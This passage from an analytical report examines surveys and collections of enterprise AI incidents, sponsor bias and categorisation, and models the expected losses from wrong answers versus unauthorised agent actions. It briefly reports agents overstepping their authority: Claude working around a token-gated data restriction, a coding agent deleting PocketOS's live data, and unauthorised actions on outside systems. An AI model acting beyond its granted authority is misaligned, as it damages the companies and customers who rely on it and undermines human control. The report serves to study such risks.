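The shares for any event range from 65% to 99%, and those for more serious events from 23% to 39%. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) fits the lower range, reporting that nearly one in three organisations had a "major" AI security incident in the past year. The agreement is partly luck, because the surveys count different things as serious, from losing a million dollars to having to correct a wrong action. Still, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the organisations in these surveys seem to have had a serious incident. McKinsey's 8% is well below that, perhaps because its respondents counted only events that somebody had formally logged.

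### Who answers, and for how many systems

In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East reported that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that all 3,221 respondents were themselves in executive management, so any incident they had heard about had, in a sense, already reached senior leadership. IBM's question may therefore not be a stricter test than McKinsey's, even though most minor incidents never get that far. A better sign of seriousness is that 40% of the organisations with such an incident, or about a third of the whole sample, changed their AI governance policy because of it.

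IBM surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and size matters a great deal when one incident is enough to count. Suppose each AI system has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a company with n systems has at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That gives 5% for a company with five systems, 63% for one with 100 and 95% for one with 300, even though the systems are equally reliable at all three.

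Surveys also differ in whether their respondents use agents at all. Everyone in the Rubrik study worked at an organisation with agents in live use. If three in ten companies had live agents and 98% of those had a disruptive incident, about 29% of all companies would have had one. The period a survey covers also affects its figure. Kroll's 76% covers two years, so the annual share could be anywhere from 38%, if different companies had incidents each year, to 76%, if the same ones did. If incidents in the two years were independent, it would be 51%.

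Companies with better monitoring can look worse when compared by how often they withdraw AI agents. A survey of 2,527 decision-makers by the communications company Sinch found that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. Among those with the most mature governance, the share was 81%, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. Kroll found the opposite pattern for incidents, which affected 89% of organisations with very low security maturity and 54% of those with very high maturity. Both findings could be right, because good controls may prevent incidents while also making a company quicker to withdraw an agent that goes wrong. A company that never reads its chatbot's conversations has no reason to withdraw it.

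Among AvePoint's respondents, 72% of those who were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised access to data had an AI-related incident of that kind, compared with 62% of the "extremely confident". AvePoint suggests that confidence itself may be a warning sign, because so many confident organisations had incidents. Its figures don't show this, since the more confident of these two groups was less likely to have had one.

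### What the sponsors sell

Most of the high figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell protection against the incidents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) states that AvePoint commissioned the survey of 750 people that produced the 88.4% figure. The respondents all worked in finance, healthcare or government, so a retailer can learn little from the figure about other retailers. AvePoint's report also argues repeatedly for an "agent management platform", whose features closely match what AvePoint sells.

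Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey of 418 professionals and wrote the questionnaire with the Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance's analysts handled the data, but Token could still have influenced the results by helping to choose the questions. It seems odd that no respondent reported an incident without material business impact, since more than half of the cases reported in EMA's survey were near misses. Token's respondents may have counted only harmful events as incidents, or the form may have made "no impact" an unlikely answer.

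The Cloud Security Alliance also ran a survey for Zenity, which is a useful comparison with the one for Token because the publisher is the same. It found that 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, 18 percentage points below the figure in the Token survey. The wording may explain much of the difference, since "security incident" is narrower than "incident". Press coverage can lose this distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* described Token's "AI agent-related incidents" as cybersecurity incidents.

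BSI, the British standards body, sells certification and training, so it too stands to gain from companies' concern about AI. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats the main findings of its study *The cost of AI failure*: 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year, and 38% had an AI governance programme. "Failure" could cover both an hour when the chatbot was offline and a leak of customers' addresses. The headline of Mills (2026), *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, makes the finding sound worse by adding breaches and bias, which come from other research.

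A year earlier, BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) reported that 32% of leaders considered AI a source of risk or weakness for their business. The increase from 32% to 75% doesn't mean that failures more than doubled, because a company can have a failure, fix it quickly and reasonably not regard AI as a weakness.

### ChatSee's collection and OWASP's

Finding out which failure is more common requires collecting and sorting incidents rather than counting companies, and the results also conflict. The vendor ChatSee analysed more than 10,000 failures of AI in enterprises between 2023 and 2026. Ellison reports that fewer than 10% involved hallucination and concludes that companies have worried too much about it. In OWASP's record of 6,639 incidents, however, misinformation ranked near the top.

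These results may not contradict each other, because one is a share and the other a rank. Prompt injection would have fallen outside OWASP's top ten if ranked by incidents alone, so OWASP must have sorted its records into at least 11 categories. If 11 categories were equally common, each would hold about 9% of the records, so a category slightly above that could rank first with less than 10%.

The number of categories also affects the shares. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, sorted public incidents from the first half of 2026 into five main categories and put hallucination at about 35%. Five broad categories will usually each have a larger share than 11 narrow ones. An agency's blog is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it shows how much hallucination's share can change with the categories used.

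The definitions differ too. Ellison describes hallucination as a model making up a fact or a citation, while OWASP's misinformation category also covers other credible but wrong output. If the assistant repeats a 60-day deadline from an old manual, it makes a factual error without making anything up. ChatSee could have filed that case under bad data or a failed customer request, so its "under 10%" is best read as a figure for invention, which is only one kind of factual error.

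The two collections also draw on different sources. ChatSee's covers enterprises, so it suits claims about them, but the failures it includes depend on where ChatSee, a vendor, found them. If they came from its customers' systems, they would include many small failures that never become public, but only at companies that chose to buy its product. If they came from news reports, they would favour dramatic failures. OWASP's public databases include cases outside companies and miss most of the failures companies keep private.

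OWASP's record is the better evidence for the claim that factual errors often do harm that outsiders notice. ChatSee's collection may be better evidence of what goes wrong inside companies, but it can't support the conclusion that factual error is now a minor problem. The 10% figure also combines events from 2023 to 2026, so it can't show what is happening "now", as Ellison's article puts it, though a year-by-year count could.

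Mills reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, and that the largest group involved agents acting on outside systems without authorisation. During those months, Anthropic published its report on Claude's unintended actions. One developer's report can add many cases at once, so a three-month count may reflect what developers disclose as much as how their agents behave.

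None of these collections records how many times the systems ran without failing. If companies had 900 incidents with chatbots and 100 with agents, but used chatbots 100 times as often, agents would be about 11 times as likely to fail on each use. Mend.io, which sells software security tools, concludes from OWASP's record that the most expensive failures have no attacker, but a count of incidents can show only which failures are common, not how much they cost.

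### Where to file a deletion

Some incidents belong to two categories. The most common worry among AvePoint's respondents was an agent "making an incorrect judgment or taking an inappropriate action" that damages data. That survey option combines factual error with overreach, so the answers can't show which one respondents feared.

Two questions distinguish factual error from agent overreach: whether the information the system's answer or action depended on was true, and whether the action was within the system's authority.

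| | Action within authority | Action outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief true** | The refund agent pays 60 dollars for a kettle that did arrive broken: no failure | Claude works around a restriction on data that requires a token: overreach |
| **Belief false** | Air Canada's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong rule on bereavement fares: factual error | A coding agent deletes PocketOS's live data, apparently taking it for test data: both |

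The PocketOS case is less certain than its place in the table suggests, because the only evidence of what the agent believed is its own explanation. Logs can show which command an agent sent, but they rarely show the reason it was sent.

A useful test for mixed cases is whether the company would have allowed the action if the agent's belief had been true. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete a storage volume, even in the test environment, so the deletion would have been overreach either way. Suppose instead that the retailer tells an agent to clear out its old test databases, and the agent deletes a live one with a similar name. The main failure is then the factual error, because the agent would have been following its instructions if the database had been a test copy. The damage to the retailer is the same in either case.

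Two companies could also report the same mistake as different failures if they define their agents' authority differently. Suppose the refund agent misreads a date and pays an expired claim for 60 dollars. If the retailer has authorised refunds only for valid claims, the payment is outside the agent's authority. If it has authorised refunds of up to 100 dollars for claims the agent judges to be valid, the same payment is a factual error within its authority.

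The next table shows how this can change a ranking. It uses 100 invented incidents: 40 with only a false belief, 30 with only an unauthorised action, and 30 with both.

| Rule for the 30 mixed incidents | Factual error | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| File under the false belief | 70 | 30 |
| File under the unauthorised action | 40 | 60 |
| File by whether the action would have been allowed if the belief were true (assuming half would) | 55 | 45 |
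| Count under both | 70 | 60 |

Filing by the action puts overreach well ahead, and every other rule puts factual error first. The incidents are the same throughout.

This may explain part of the disagreement between the real collections. OWASP's leaders stress that a wrong answer can turn into a wrong action, so they have reason to file a mixed case under misinformation. The AI Incident Database's largest recent group is defined by what the agents did. A company keeping its own log should record both answers for every incident, which takes one extra column and lets anyone apply a different rule later.

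### 200 wrong answers or one bad payment

Once the retailer has sorted its incidents, it can compare what they cost. A simple estimate of expected loss multiplies four numbers:

expected loss = uses × failure rate × share not caught × cost per failure

All the figures in this example are invented. In a month, the document assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 1% are wrong. Checks catch 80% of the errors, and each one they miss costs 15 dollars:

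100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 15 = 3,000 dollars

The refund agent handles 10,000 tasks in the same month and goes beyond its authority in 0.02% of them, or two. Controls stop half of these, and each one that gets through costs 20,000 dollars, perhaps because the agent approves a whole batch of claims at once:

10,000 × 0.0002 × 0.50 × 20,000 = 20,000 dollars

The assistant lets through 200 failures for every one from the agent, so it would dominate any incident count. The agent still costs nearly seven times as much. But if the retailer improves its controls so that they stop 95% of the unauthorised actions, the agent's expected loss falls sharply:

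10,000 × 0.0002 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 2,000 dollars

The assistant now costs more than the agent. Both systems lose 3,000 dollars when the controls stop 92.5% of unauthorised actions, and the order reverses at that point. This can happen without any change to the agent's model, tasks or error rate.

The calculation also shows that money is better spent on stopping unauthorised actions than on catching wrong answers. Raising the share of unauthorised actions stopped from 50% to 95% saves 18,000 dollars a month, while raising the share of wrong answers caught from 80% to 95% saves 2,250. Even if nobody checked the assistant, it would lose 15,000 dollars a month, which is less than the agent loses with half its unauthorised actions stopped.

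Weak oversight has no line of its own here because it is already included as the "share not caught" for both systems, and ranking it beside the other two failures would count the same losses twice. Its cost is the loss that better oversight would have prevented. The retailer would lose 55,000 dollars a month with no checks on either system and loses 23,000 with the original checks, so those checks save 32,000 dollars a month before running costs.

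Companies could estimate most of these numbers by logging the number of uses, checking a sample of answers to see how often they are wrong, and planting errors to see how many a reviewer catches. Survey answers about controls are a poor substitute. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token, 38% of respondents required human approval when an agent exceeded its scope, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically. A log entry alone does not stop the action, and whether an approval requirement stops it depends on the person approving.

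Published costs are even harder to use. Mills describes IBM research in which security incidents involving unauthorised AI tools cost an average of $5.39 million each. EY put the average loss from AI risks at £2.9 million per UK company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*. IBM's figure covers incidents at organisations that had suffered a breach, and EY's may combine hundreds of failures at each company, so neither is a sensible estimate of what one mistaken refund would cost.

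### What an average leaves out

Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't distinguish a steady cost from an occasional large loss. The assistant's errors will cost the retailer close to 3,000 dollars every month, because 200 small errors average out. With half of the agent's unauthorised actions stopped, one a month still gets through on average. If these actions happen independently, none gets through in about 37% of months, but two or more get through in about 26%, and the retailer then loses at least 40,000 dollars. A retailer with little cash might reasonably pay more to avoid the agent's losses than their average suggests.

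A very rare catastrophe can matter more than everything else in the formula. Suppose one in every thousand unauthorised actions that get through wipes out the retailer's records and costs it 50 million dollars. If one unauthorised action gets through each month, this adds 50,000 dollars to the monthly expected loss, even though the catastrophe would happen only about once in 83 years. The retailer's own figures will probably never include such a loss, and if one occurred, the business might not survive long enough for it to average out. A hard limit on what the agent can reach is therefore worth more than the ordinary calculation shows.

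The formula also counts only the company's losses. PocketOS's accounts, for example, don't include the time lost by people who came to collect rental cars after the deletion. A company can even gain from a factual error. If the assistant gives a customer a return deadline that is too early, she may keep boots she could have returned, and the retailer saves a refund. If each of the 200 uncaught answers cost a customer 40 dollars, customers would lose 8,000 dollars a month, much more than the 3,000 the retailer loses, and most might never complain.

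The agent's failure rate is usually the hardest number to find. Wrong answers in the example are 50 times as common as unauthorised actions, so the retailer can measure them fairly well from a modest sample. Unauthorised actions are so rare that a month without one is only weak evidence of a low rate. At a true rate of 0.02%, the agent has about a one in seven chance of completing 10,000 tasks without an unauthorised action. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.02%, the retailer would need about 15,000 tasks in a row without one, and it would have to be sure that it would have noticed any that occurred.

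If the retailer's estimate of 0.02% comes from finding two unauthorised actions in one month, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.07% by the usual statistical method. If half of these actions are stopped, the expected loss is between roughly 2,400 and 72,000 dollars a month. Nearly all of that range is above the assistant's 3,000 dollars, so the retailer can be fairly confident that the agent is the bigger problem. If 95% are stopped, the range is 240 to 7,200 dollars, and the retailer can no longer tell which system costs it more. It would need many more months of records to find out.
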